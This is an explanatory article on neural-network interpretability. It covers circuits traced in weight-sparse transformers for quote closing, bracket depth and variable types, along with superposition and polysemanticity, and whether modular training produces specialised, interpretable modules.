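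In this circuit the key comes from channel 985 and the value from channel 460. The query is always about the same positive number. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the query is 4, the key is 2 at the opening mark, and the key is 0 at the other 20 tokens. The scores are then 8 and 0, and the opening mark receives

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 20} \approx 0.993$$

of the attention. The head's output is almost exactly the value stored at the opening mark, whose sign gives the type. The head writes this to channel 83 at the final token, and the model produces the matching close.

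This explanation covers all 12 nodes. The MLP layer has two channel reads, two neurons and two channel writes. The attention layer has two more channel reads, a query, a key, a value and a write to channel 83. The two neurons account for six of the nine edges, and the attention head for the other three.

One step treats the query as constant, which is a simplification because it varies somewhat. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value on all kinds of code, not just on strings. This raised the model's loss by about 18% as much as removing the head's output entirely did, so the approximation is good but not exact, at least outside the task. They say they are confident that the mechanism is right for the prompts in the task.

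They are also optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Its two neurons, query-key pair and value channel have only 41 edges in total, 9 of them in the circuit, so a researcher could look at every edge.

### Counting brackets by averaging

A second circuit determines how the model closes a list. In Python, a flat list such as [5, 3] ends with one square bracket and a list of lists ends with two, so the model has to track how deeply nested the current position is.

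The circuit first detects opening brackets. Each one writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in one layer-2 attention head adds these together, so the value channel is active at opening brackets.

The second step is averaging. The head's query is almost zero, so every score is almost zero too, and softmax gives every token the same share. Instead of searching for a particular token, the head takes a plain average of the detector over all the text so far. If there are $n$ tokens, $k$ of them are opening brackets, and the detector has strength $v$ at each one, the output is

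$$m = \frac{k}{n}\,v$$

The head writes this number to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the nesting depth.

The third step applies a threshold to the depth. A head in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query and has an attention sink, an extra learned score that takes up attention without contributing any value. When the depth is small, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the depth is large, the ordinary tokens outweigh the sink and the head writes to a channel that favours two closing brackets. Softmax makes the switch sharp. As the tokens' combined score rises from 4 below the sink's to 4 above it, their share of the attention rises from about 2% to about 98%.

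So the model measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far and checks whether that exceeds a cutoff, rather than counting. This gives the same answer as counting when all the lists have similar lengths and nothing else in the text contains a bracket. Otherwise the two methods can give different answers, which let the researchers test their account.

### Two predicted failures

The following made-up numbers, with a detector strength of 1 and a cutoff of 0.07, show what should happen.

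| Text before the closing bracket | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | One bracket (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | Two brackets (correct) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 26 | 0.077 | Two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of trap. They put a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket above a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. They also gave the model nested lists of increasing length, up to about 70 elements. It closed the longer ones with only one bracket, and these errors became more common as the activation of channel 1249 fell. They ran the long-list test on the unpruned model, so the errors occurred despite thousands of other connections that could have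 corrected them.

These results are stronger evidence than the diagram. The researchers drew the diagram after seeing the circuit work on the task and chose labels such as "nesting depth" to fit what they saw, but several mechanisms could have fitted the same examples. The two predictions were about new inputs and would have failed under some natural alternatives, because only something like an average would produce both errors. A model that matched brackets properly, or ignored comments, would have handled the stray bracket correctly. A model that added up the opening brackets would have mishandled the stray bracket but handled long lists correctly, because a total of two is still two after 70 elements.

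The drop in accuracy on long lists is more informative because it is linked to channel 1249, the channel the researchers had already predicted would weaken. A drop alone would not be very surprising, since many models do worse on long inputs for many reasons.

Gao and colleagues then found that long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training, and perhaps that dense models use a similar average, though the errors alone don't show how dense models estimate depth. The finding is also the most practically useful in the study, because an explanation of a sparse model helped reveal a previously unknown failure in dense ones.

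### Tracking the type of a variable

The third circuit that the researchers examined by hand is harder, and they describe their explanation of it as partial. Early in a piece of code, a line assigns either an empty set or an empty string to a variable called "current". When the name appears again later, the model has to continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

A transformer can carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the assignment, the name comes before the type, so the model needs two steps. A head in layer 4 copies the name forward onto the token that creates the set or string, which effectively labels that token as belonging to "current". When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the token with that label and copies its type to the end of the text.

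The explanation uses seven attention channels, four for matching and three for carrying information. It describes what the two heads do together, but not all of the individual channels have simple meanings. The researchers report no test like the ones with the stray bracket and the long list, so this explanation has less support than the one for nesting depth.

### How much these circuits leave out

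The three circuits are favourable examples, which Gao and colleagues chose from the 20 tasks because they looked simple. Each took a researcher roughly a day, including time spent removing nodes by hand, because the pruning algorithm tends to keep some that hardly matter. Across the models in their scaling experiments, the average circuit had from several hundred to a few thousand edges, so a circuit with 9 edges is unusually small.

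The bracket circuit is also less self-contained than it looks in the simplified diagram, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The parts shown there have many more connections to the rest of the model.

| Circuit | Parts in the explanation | Edges joining those parts to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 |
| Bracket depth | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 through parts left out of the drawing |
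| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |

The bracket drawing omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer. The researchers concluded that these mostly repeat or amplify existing signals, so they removed them and scaled up two of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, since it lets one node stand in for several that might be doing different things.

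To check, they replaced the layer-3 signal with a straight-line function of the layer-2 signal and ran the model on ordinary code. This did about 18% as much damage as deleting the signal. A similar replacement for the last MLP layer did about 22% as much damage as deleting that layer. Most of what these parts contribute is therefore redundant, but the rest is still unexplained. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket or variable circuits without task-specific examples to guide them.

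The depth signal is also difficult to explain because its size carries information, with different levels for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. A label based only on when a channel is active would miss these differences. A researcher also has to account for how strongly the channel responds, and the strength of that response was the source of the long-list failure.

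### Follow-up work in 2026

Other researchers have since reproduced the main finding and covered more of the models' behaviour, but mostly in less depth. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new weight-sparse models on simple English stories. For two tasks about choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. For a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found that the pruning method can produce circuits that don't match what the full model does.

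OpenAI has released the model behind the bracket and variable circuits as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so others can easily study it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a sparse coding model from the same work to describe single weights. Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* (2026) instead surveyed 106 Python constructs at once, including loops, import statements and built-in functions such as "print".

Wilam ran 63,800 short programs through a released model and recorded which MLP output channels were active at the last token. For each programming construct, he kept the channels that stayed active whatever the construct was combined with. To distinguish responses to the construct from responses to the word, he checked whether those channels were also active when the keyword appeared only in a comment, a string or a variable name. Among the most strongly active channels in one late layer, 10 of the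 16 for simple one-line statements such as "break" responded only to the construct, compared with none of the 36 for built-in functions.

This covers far more of Python than the three hand-traced circuits, but it doesn't show how the model computes anything, because the sets of channels that Wilam calls circuits include no connections. He also didn't ablate these sets, and he notes that some may have no effect on the model's output.

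In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested circuits by ablation in a small story-writing model. The model's weights are dense, but only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active for any token. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of its normal probability. When the researchers removed those 11, the word's probability fell to about a fifth of normal. They repeated the search on 15 more examples, and 14 of them needed at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12.

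The circuit for "eat" includes a neuron that responds to hunger. Forcing that neuron's activation strongly negative made words for eating less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. But each of these circuits explains only one prediction in one sentence, whereas the string-closing circuit covers a whole class of prompts. None of these follow-ups traces a substantially larger behaviour from input to output.

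Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trouble keeping circuits small in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that sparse models take far more compute to train than dense ones. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both as open problems.

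## Why a separated module can still mix features

Cutting every connection that leaves a module stops its features from affecting units in other modules. But it doesn't limit how many features enter the module or how many of them share a unit. A network could therefore split into separate modules and still be full of units that each respond to several unrelated features.

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) compared BIMT with four other ways of training a small network to read handwritten digits and found that BIMT gave the smallest circuits. But he wrote that the biggest threat to interpretability was that training for modularity might strip the network down until all its units were polysemantic, in which case "discovering sub-networks will not directly lead to interpretable modules." He left the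 question for future work.

The features a network needs depend on its task, so removing units doesn't change which features it needs. If the task calls for 30 features and training leaves only 10 working units, the network has to drop some features or put several on the same unit.

### Two features on one unit

In the earlier example of two features sharing a unit, each feature was either present or absent. In Elhage and colleagues' set-up, features also vary in size. Each feature is usually zero, but with probability $p$ it is active and takes a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

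Take two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one hidden unit. The unit computes the difference between them, and two ReLUs read it back:

$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \text{ReLU}(-h)$$

As before, the outputs are wrong only when both features are active. With $x_1$ at 0.7 and $x_2$ at 0.4, the unit's activation is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Each output is too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two feature values. The total squared error is always $2s^2$, where $s$ is the smaller value.

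To get the average error, we need the average of $s^2$. Both features exceed some value $t$ with probability $(1-t)^2$, so $s$ has density $2(1-t)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{6}$$

The average error when both features are active is therefore 1/3. Both are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected error over all inputs is

$$\frac{p^2}{3}$$

For $p = 0.05$ this is about 0.0008.

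The alternative is to reserve the unit for $x_1$ and always guess the average of $x_2$. The error is then the variance of $x_2$:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

For $p = 0.05$, this is about 0.016, or 19 times the error of sharing. The two errors are equal at $p = 4/7$, so sharing has the lower error for any feature active less than about 57% of the time.

Suppose $x_1$ stands for a dog's snout and $x_2$ for a car door. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate the unit most would see snouts and might label it a snout detector. But car doors affect the unit just as often and as strongly, with the opposite sign. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations that tries to predict a feature) would also be misleading, because it could explain only half the variance of either feature from this unit, while the ReLUs explain about 97%. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally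 that a poor score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent.

The hidden unit in this example has no ReLU of its own, so it can be negative, as can the channels of a transformer's residual stream. The string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues traced uses the same kind of code to distinguish double quotation marks from single ones. This code causes no confusion there because the two features are closely related and an opening mark can't be both.

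### Perfect modules with mixed units

Now put two of these units side by side. Unit A carries $x_1 - x_2$ and unit B carries $x_3 - x_4$. With inputs as rows and hidden units as columns, the first layer's weights are

$$W = \left(\begin{array}{c|c} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ \hline 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{array}\right)$$

No weight crosses between the modules in this layer or the output layer, so each layer has a clusterability of exactly 1, but both units are still polysemantic.

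The grouping is also arbitrary. Because the four features are independent, swapping $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives another pair of perfectly separate modules with the same error but different mixtures. Perfect separation therefore doesn't show that the features in a module belong together.

Comparing this network with two others shows what clusterability can detect. In the first, each hidden unit serves a single feature, and the network outputs the average of the other two features. The second is the shared network with its two hidden units rotated by 45 degrees and its output weights adjusted so that it gives the same outputs. The figures for $p = 0.05$ are below.

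| Network | Clusterability | Features affecting each unit | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features share each unit | 1 | 2 | 0.0017 |
| One feature per unit, other two guessed | 1 | 1 | 0.0321 |
| Shared network, rotated | 0.5 | 4 | 0.0017 |

The rotated network is less clusterable than the other two, so a penalty on connections between modules would push the network away from mixing four features in each unit. The penalty helps because a unit can only mix the features that reach its module. But the shared units are as clusterable as the single-feature units and have a much lower error, so training for both accuracy and clusterability would favor shared units.

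### What a wiring penalty measures

The wiring penalty that Liu and colleagues define for BIMT has no term for how many features a unit represents or whether those features are related, so it affects whether features share a unit only indirectly.

Suppose the network has a spare hidden unit, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ could either share one unit or have one each. Sharing takes four weights of size 1, two into the unit and two out of it. Separate units also take four weights of size 1, one into and one out of each unit. If $A = 0$, the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so it is the same for both arrangements.

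BIMT penalises longer connections more, so it somewhat favours using the spare unit over sharing one. Suppose neighbouring units are 0.5 apart and the layers are also 0.5 apart. A separate unit can sit directly between its own input and output, so its two connections each have length 0.5 and the total penalty for both features is 2. A shared unit can't line up with both features, so its connections cover an extra 0.5 on the way in and an extra 0.5 on the way out, for a total of 3. This difference comes only from geometry, so the penalty would be the same if the features were related, such as a dog's snout and a dog's ear.

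Other constraints don't provide even this much. Golechha and colleagues penalise weights between modules, so their penalty doesn't apply to a shared unit inside a module. Gao and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights, but both arrangements have four, so the limit doesn't favour either one.

When there is no spare unit, a penalty on weights can prevent sharing only by making the network drop a feature. Dropping $x_2$ removes two weights, which outweighs the loss of accuracy if the penalty is strong enough. The remaining unit is then monosemantic because the network no longer represents car doors.

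### Mixed units with room to spare

In the cases so far, features shared units because there were too few units. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that sparsity pressure can also leave unrelated features on the same unit, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. They described their model in an earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*.

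Their network has $n$ features and $m$ hidden units, with $m$ at least as large as $n$. It uses the same weights to store a feature and to read it back. Each training input contains exactly one active feature, with value 1. If $W_i$ is the list of weights joining feature $i$ to the hidden units, training minimises

$$\sum_i \left[ \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i \rVert_1 \right]$$

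The first term is smallest when the output reproduces the feature at full strength. The second penalises features that point in similar directions, because each would then show up in the other's output. The third is an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Since each input contains a single feature of size 1, the activations are that feature's weights, so this is also an L1 penalty on weights. BIMT uses the same kind of penalty when $A = 0$.

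The first and third terms together produce a contest between units. The first makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, with the dividing line at about

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the threshold below which weights are eliminated is 0.1 when $\lVert W_i \rVert^2$ reaches 0.9, and 0.5 when it reaches 0.98. The threshold rises during training, eliminating larger and larger weights until each feature has only one left. The feature usually stays with the unit that happened to start with the largest weight for it.

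Two features have the same winning unit with probability $1/m$. Half the time their weights on that unit have the same sign. The features then interfere, and at least one of them loses its place on the unit. The other half of the time the weights have opposite signs, which gives the same arrangement as $x_1 - x_2$. The ReLUs tell the two features apart, nothing pushes them away from each other, and the unit stays polysemantic. Counting all pairs of features gives an expected number of polysemantic units of

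$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic units in a network with 256 units and about 4 in a network with 4,096. In the smaller network, if every feature ends up on exactly one unit, another 64 units must represent no feature. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the formula was fairly accurate.

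Adding units is therefore an inefficient way to reduce polysemanticity. With 256 features, the expected number of polysemantic units falls below one only when there are more than about 16,000 units. The researchers suggest another method, which they had not tried. It duplicates a mixed unit, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise and resumes training. Ideally, each copy would then take over one feature.

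Without the L1 penalty, nothing would line this network's features up with its units, and almost every unit would respond a little to almost every feature. The penalty removes most of that mixing, so sparsity pressure makes the units less mixed overall, even though it leaves some accidental pairs behind. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* found that noise in the units can leave such pairs too.

A commenter on the earlier report objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if they did. The objection seems fair, because all the error in the two-feature example above came from inputs with both features active. Training on such inputs would push a network with spare units to separate the features. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that someone should test this, but replied that most unrelated features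 rarely occur together. They also noted that L1 penalties on activations are uncommon in practice. Such penalties are more common in networks trained to be interpretable, where the method often consists entirely of some kind of sparsity pressure.

### Superposition often comes in blocks

Elhage and colleagues found that superposition can produce separate groups by itself. They trained a network to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 hidden dimensions. As the features became rarer, the network arranged them in small geometric figures. Some formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and others formed triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. Different figures occupied subspaces at right angles, so each feature interfered only with others in its own figure.

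Elhage and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is useful because interference from many features at once could be very harmful. If so, separation makes superposition less harmful. They also warn that the geometry may be partly specific to their small model.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained the pattern in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its capacity is

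$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. Two features in an opposite pair have capacity 1/2 each, and three features in an equilateral triangle have 2/3 each. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any arrangement that reaches this limit consists of one or more blocks, and that features can interfere only within a block.

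Block size matters for interpretation. With many small blocks, units can be chosen so that each mixes only a few features, whereas units in a large block will mix many. The networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to form small blocks, but the model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed put all its shared features into one large block. Imposed modules could help by lining up small blocks with particular units, as the table above shows for pairs. But a module with hundreds of units is big enough to hold a large block.

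Scherlis and colleagues also worked out when sharing lowers the error in their own model, in which the units have to compute squares of features rather than only store them. Sharing can help only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and then equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, has kurtosis $1.8/p$, so the condition is $p < 0.6$. This is close to the threshold of 4/7 for the pair of features above, although the two models are quite different. Importance also matters, since the network gives each of the most important features its own dimension and doesn't represent the least important ones. Neither condition depends on how the unit connects to other modules.

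Fixing the size of modules can even create a shortage of units. Suppose a layer has four units and the task needs four features. An ordinary network can give each feature its own unit. But if the layer is split into two modules of two units, the first module might need three of the features and the second only one. The first module then has to fit three features into two units, so at least one unit will be polysemantic unless the network drops a feature, while the second module has a spare unit. This could happen with the method of Golechha and colleagues, which fixes modules of equal size before training. BIMT is less likely to have this problem because it doesn't set module sizes in advance.

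### Whether modules leave less room for superposition

Golechha and colleagues make a theoretical argument for the opposite view. A layer can hold far more features than it has units if their directions only have to be nearly at right angles, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each module has fewer dimensions than the whole layer, so dividing the layer into modules should enormously reduce the number of available directions.

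Their starting point is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about squeezing points into fewer dimensions. It guarantees that $M$ points will fit into $n$ dimensions, with each squared distance between them changing by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, whenever

$$M < e^{\varepsilon^2 n / 8}$$

Golechha and colleagues apply this to $M$ directions that start out at right angles. In an undivided layer, $n$ is the total number of units. In a modular layer, each module has its own smaller $n$, and the numbers of directions in the modules are added together. For 1,024 units and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives the following values.

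| Number of modules | Units in each | Directions given by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 80 trillion |
| 4 | 256 | about 12,000 |
| 8 | 128 | about 440 |
| 16 | 64 | about 120 |

Four modules reduce the figure by a factor of more than six billion. Golechha and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this would help sparse autoencoders find feature directions in a layer's activations by giving them a much smaller space to search. Even 12,000 directions is nearly 12 for every unit, so there would still be plenty of room for superposition.

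A more basic problem with the argument is that the lemma gives only a lower limit on how many directions will fit. In the last two rows of the table, the formula gives about 440 directions for eight modules, but the layer still has 1,024 units, and their axes are 1,024 directions at exactly right angles. The true maximum therefore can't be lower than 1,024. A smaller lower limit for modular layers doesn't prove that they hold fewer features, and Golechha and colleagues would need an upper limit to show that.

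Upper limits do exist. Shi and colleagues review one called the Welch bound, which applies to the overlap between directions (the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring sign). If $d$ directions share $m$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than $m$, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - m}{m(d - 1)}}$$

Suppose no two directions may overlap by more than 0.05. The Welch bound then allows at most 709 directions in a module of 256 units, so four such modules can hold at most 2,836. The bound sets no limit for an undivided layer of 1,024 units at this tolerance, because the overlap it forces never exceeds about 0.031, however many directions there are. Modules can therefore limit the number of directions, and Golechha and colleagues are probably right that dividing a layer leaves less room. But this limit is still almost three directions per unit, and at looser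 tolerances, such as 0.5, the bound sets no limit for the modules either.

A network also can't necessarily use every direction it has room for. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features represented by directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a ReLU recovers it perfectly. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were active. The number of usable features therefore depends on how many are active together.

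Capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues use the term, doesn't shrink this way. The limit for four modules of 256 units is 4 × 256 = 1,024, the same as for the undivided layer. If a network needs 2,000 features, each gets about half a dimension on average in both cases. Reducing the number of possible directions from trillions to thousands makes no difference to a network that would have used only 2,000 of them.

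The exponential figures also concern only storage, but networks have to compute with their features too. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for a family of tasks in which a layer computes many yes-or-no features from others. In these tasks, the number of features that $m$ units can compute grows no faster than about $m^2/\log m$. If this limit applied separately to each module, dividing 1,024 units into four equal modules would lower the total limit by a factor of about three, leaving it far above the number of units.

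## Do separate modules do separate jobs?

A module whose units each mix several features could still have a single job. One module might recognise trucks and another ships, even if nobody could label an individual unit in either. Whether this happens depends on how structural modularity relates to functional modularity. A network is structurally modular when its units connect densely within modules and sparsely between them, and functionally modular when its modules are specialised.

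*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) bases its idea of functional modularity partly on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work. A functional module performs one part of a larger task and responds only to certain kinds of input. Damaging it leaves the other modules working, and it has limited access to information from elsewhere in the system. A wiring constraint directly controls only this last property, and researchers who impose one hope the others will follow.

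### Two digits and two modules

Béna and Goodman tested this with a task designed to make specialisation easy, and described their first experiments in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021). Their network has two modules of 100 units each. Every unit connects to all the others in its own module, and each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit. If the two digits are both even or both odd, the network has to output the digit given to one module. Otherwise it has to output the digit given to the other.

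Neither module can tell by itself which digit the network should name. Each only needs to know whether the other module's digit is odd or even, which is one bit of information. An efficient solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and send that one bit to the other.

The researchers varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. A module with $n$ units has $n^2$ internal connections and sends $pn^2$ connections to the other module, so the share of connections that stay inside a module is $1/(1+p)$. The standard modularity score, $Q$, subtracts the share expected by chance, which is one half for two equal modules:

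$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The highest possible score is therefore 0.5. For modules of 100 units, the formula gives the following values.

| Fraction of cross-connections ($p$) | Cross-connections in each direction | Share of connections inside modules | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.176 | about 1,760 | 85% | 0.35 |
| 0.111 | about 1,110 | 90% | 0.40 |
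| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 99.99% | just under 0.50 |

There is no agreed way to measure specialisation, so the researchers used three measures. For the bottleneck measure, they placed a layer of five units between each module and its output. After training, they froze everything except the connections from those five units to the output, which they retrained to name one of the digits. A specialised module should do well on its own digit and badly on the other. Without the bottleneck, retraining the output worked very well even when the module's internal weights were random, so the result was not evidence of what the module had learned.

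The weight-mask measure finds the 5% of weights that best recognise a given digit and checks which module they are in. The correlation measure compares a module's activity on pairs of inputs that have one digit in common. If a module is specialised, its activity should stay similar when only the other module's digit changes. Each measure is converted to a score that is 0 when a module is equally involved with both digits and 1 when it is involved only with its own.

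All three scores rose as the network became more modular, but not by much until it was already highly modular. At $Q = 0.35$ there was little or no specialisation. The bottleneck and correlation scores began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained. The weight-mask score began to rise earlier, but only slightly until about $Q = 0.4$.

The table suggests why. Even at a score of 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.5, about 1,760 connections run in each direction between the modules, although only a single bit needs to cross. That is enough for each module to receive detailed information about the other's digit, and nothing in the training discourages the network from using it.

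### Inputs, size and time

In the 2025 study, Béna and Goodman repeated the experiment with modules of 25 units, which have little more capacity than the task requires. They kept the correlation measure and replaced the other two. In module probing, they trained a separate network to identify each digit from one module's activity. In module ablation, they trained one output layer to read the digits from both modules, then switched off a module to see which digit was read less accurately. They again found only weak specialisation, even above $Q = 0.4$, and all three measures rose sharply as $Q$ neared its maximum.

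The study also shows that specialisation depends on the modules' inputs and size as well as their wiring. The number of cross-connections mattered most when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on module size. The modules then divided the work only if they were too small for either one to recognise both digits by itself.

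Specialisation also depends on the data. In some experiments the researchers made the two digits more likely to match. This prevented specialisation, because identifying one digit then gave a module a lot of information about the other. Specialisation was stronger when the modules had to recognise letters from two separate sets, since learning to recognise one set helped less with the other.

Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single input. When the modules had many cross-connections, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy pictures, it kept dropping because each step brought more information worth sharing. If only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. A label such as "the module for the left digit" may therefore become wrong within a few steps.

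Béna and Goodman used small networks on an artificial task, and they acknowledge that such a simple setting might prevent specialisation. But the task has two obvious parts and each module receives the input for one of them, so it is hard to think of a setting where moderate separation should have worked better.

### A result that changed between versions

Béna and Goodman fixed the number of cross-connections in advance. Golechha and colleagues instead used a penalty to discourage them during training, and applied it to image classifiers and language models. They assign the units of a layer to four equal modules and minimise

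$$\ell = \ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum C$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, $C$ is the clusterability of each layer they want to make modular, and $\lambda$ sets how much clusterability matters. They simply put neighbouring units together, because choosing the groups more carefully made no difference by the end of training.

The penalty is very effective at changing the wiring. In Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, an image classifier reached a clusterability of 0.99. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two rounds of further training raised clusterability from 0.24 (roughly chance for four modules) to 0.97.

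To find out what the modules did, the researchers ran the classifier with only one module switched on, and then with only that module switched off. They concluded in their 2024 paper that modules specialised in particular classes of image. An extended version from February 2025, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, gave examples. One module could recognise deer by itself, and the network could not recognise them without it. Another did the same for trucks. A third mainly recognised ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

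In the July 2025 revision, Golechha and colleagues reported instead that their modular networks showed no more specialisation than ordinary ones. They had tested the image classifier and three language models (GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and Gemma on chemistry text). They also changed the title to *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, which no longer claims that modularity aids interpretability. Golechha withdrew the 2024 paper the next day, but may have done so only because the 2025 work extends it.

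The main difference is the comparison with ordinary networks, which matters because arbitrary groups of units in an ordinary network can also look specialized. The charts behind the deer and truck examples covered only the modular classifier.

The February version did compare a modular GPT-2 with an ordinary one, but its main text misinterpreted the result. The researchers took text that the intact model predicted correctly, left one module on at a time, and counted how many of the four modules failed alone. In a specialised model this count should usually be three, because only one module can predict the text correctly. The modular model often scored one, which means three modules could each predict it alone. The main text said these examples needed only one or two modules and treated them as evidence of specialisation. An appendix to the same version explains the count correctly, and on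 that reading the modules were largely redundant.

In the ordinary model, no single module was enough for about 30% of the examples, compared with about 1% in the modular model. The penalty therefore made the modules less dependent on each other, but they also became more alike in what they could do.

The researchers also trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. Every part of it became completely modular, and it still solved the task. Its embeddings had the same structure as those of ordinary networks, which suggests that it used the same algorithm. But its modules did not each handle a different part of the problem, and neither did the voting modules that Liu and colleagues found in their clock-addition network.

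Rossigneux and Haroun later tried the clusterability penalty on photographs from 100 classes. They recorded which of four modules responded most strongly to each photograph and calculated the mutual information between the module, $Z$, and the class, $Y$:

$$\text{MI}(Y; Z) = \sum_{y,z} p(y,z) \log \frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

This score is 0 if knowing the module reveals nothing about the class. With four equally used modules, it reaches its maximum of about 1.39 when all inputs from a given class go to the same module. The ordinary network scored 0.036 and the penalised one 0.049, both less than 4% of the maximum.

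The penalty may have had so little effect because the classifier of Golechha and colleagues has a dense layer before the modular one, so every module can receive information about the whole image. Béna and Goodman tested a similar condition, in which modules shared inputs, and found that the modules specialised only if they were too small to do everything.

### Smaller circuits without specialised modules

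The claim about smaller circuits remained after the revision. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the difference in circuit size averaged 61% and ranged from 33% to 90% across the ten classes. On handwritten digits, it averaged about 38% and ranged from 8% to 68%.

A sceptic could say this is automatic, because a modular network has lost most of the connections between its modules, and its circuits can't contain the lost connections. Those connections are only a small part of the whole network, but the circuits are also only a small part of it.

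In the layer sizes that Golechha and colleagues list, the modular layer connects 64 units to 64 others, for a total of 4,096 connections. With four modules of 16 units each, 1,024 of these (4 × 16 × 16) are inside modules and 3,072 are between them. The connections between modules are about 1.1% of the network's roughly 267,000 weights.

In the 2024 charts, every CIFAR-10 circuit contains less than 1% of the network's weights. If a modular circuit contained 0.5% of the weights, an ordinary circuit 61% larger would contain about 0.8%, a difference of only about 0.3 percentage points.

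So the penalty suppresses more connections than any of these circuits contains. Although the suppressed connections are a small share of the network, losing them could explain why the circuits are smaller. This isn't proven, because the ordinary circuits might not have used many of them.

### Modules named after their jobs

Neural module networks use hand-built modules to answer questions that take several steps. For example, to check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the network runs a short program. A "find" module locates the dogs, a "filter" module keeps the black ones, and a "count" module counts all the dogs and then the black dogs. If the two counts are equal, the sentence is true.

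Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the modules can divide the work differently from the way the program lays it out. In that case, the program is a misleading explanation of how the network reached its answer. Subramanian and colleagues checked for this by marking the correct output of each module in 536 examples. For pictures, a module outputs a set of boxes around objects. The researchers scored these with F1, which combines the share of the module's boxes that are correct with the share of the correct boxes that it finds. The best achievable score was 0.89, because the boxes came from a separate object detector that misses some objects.

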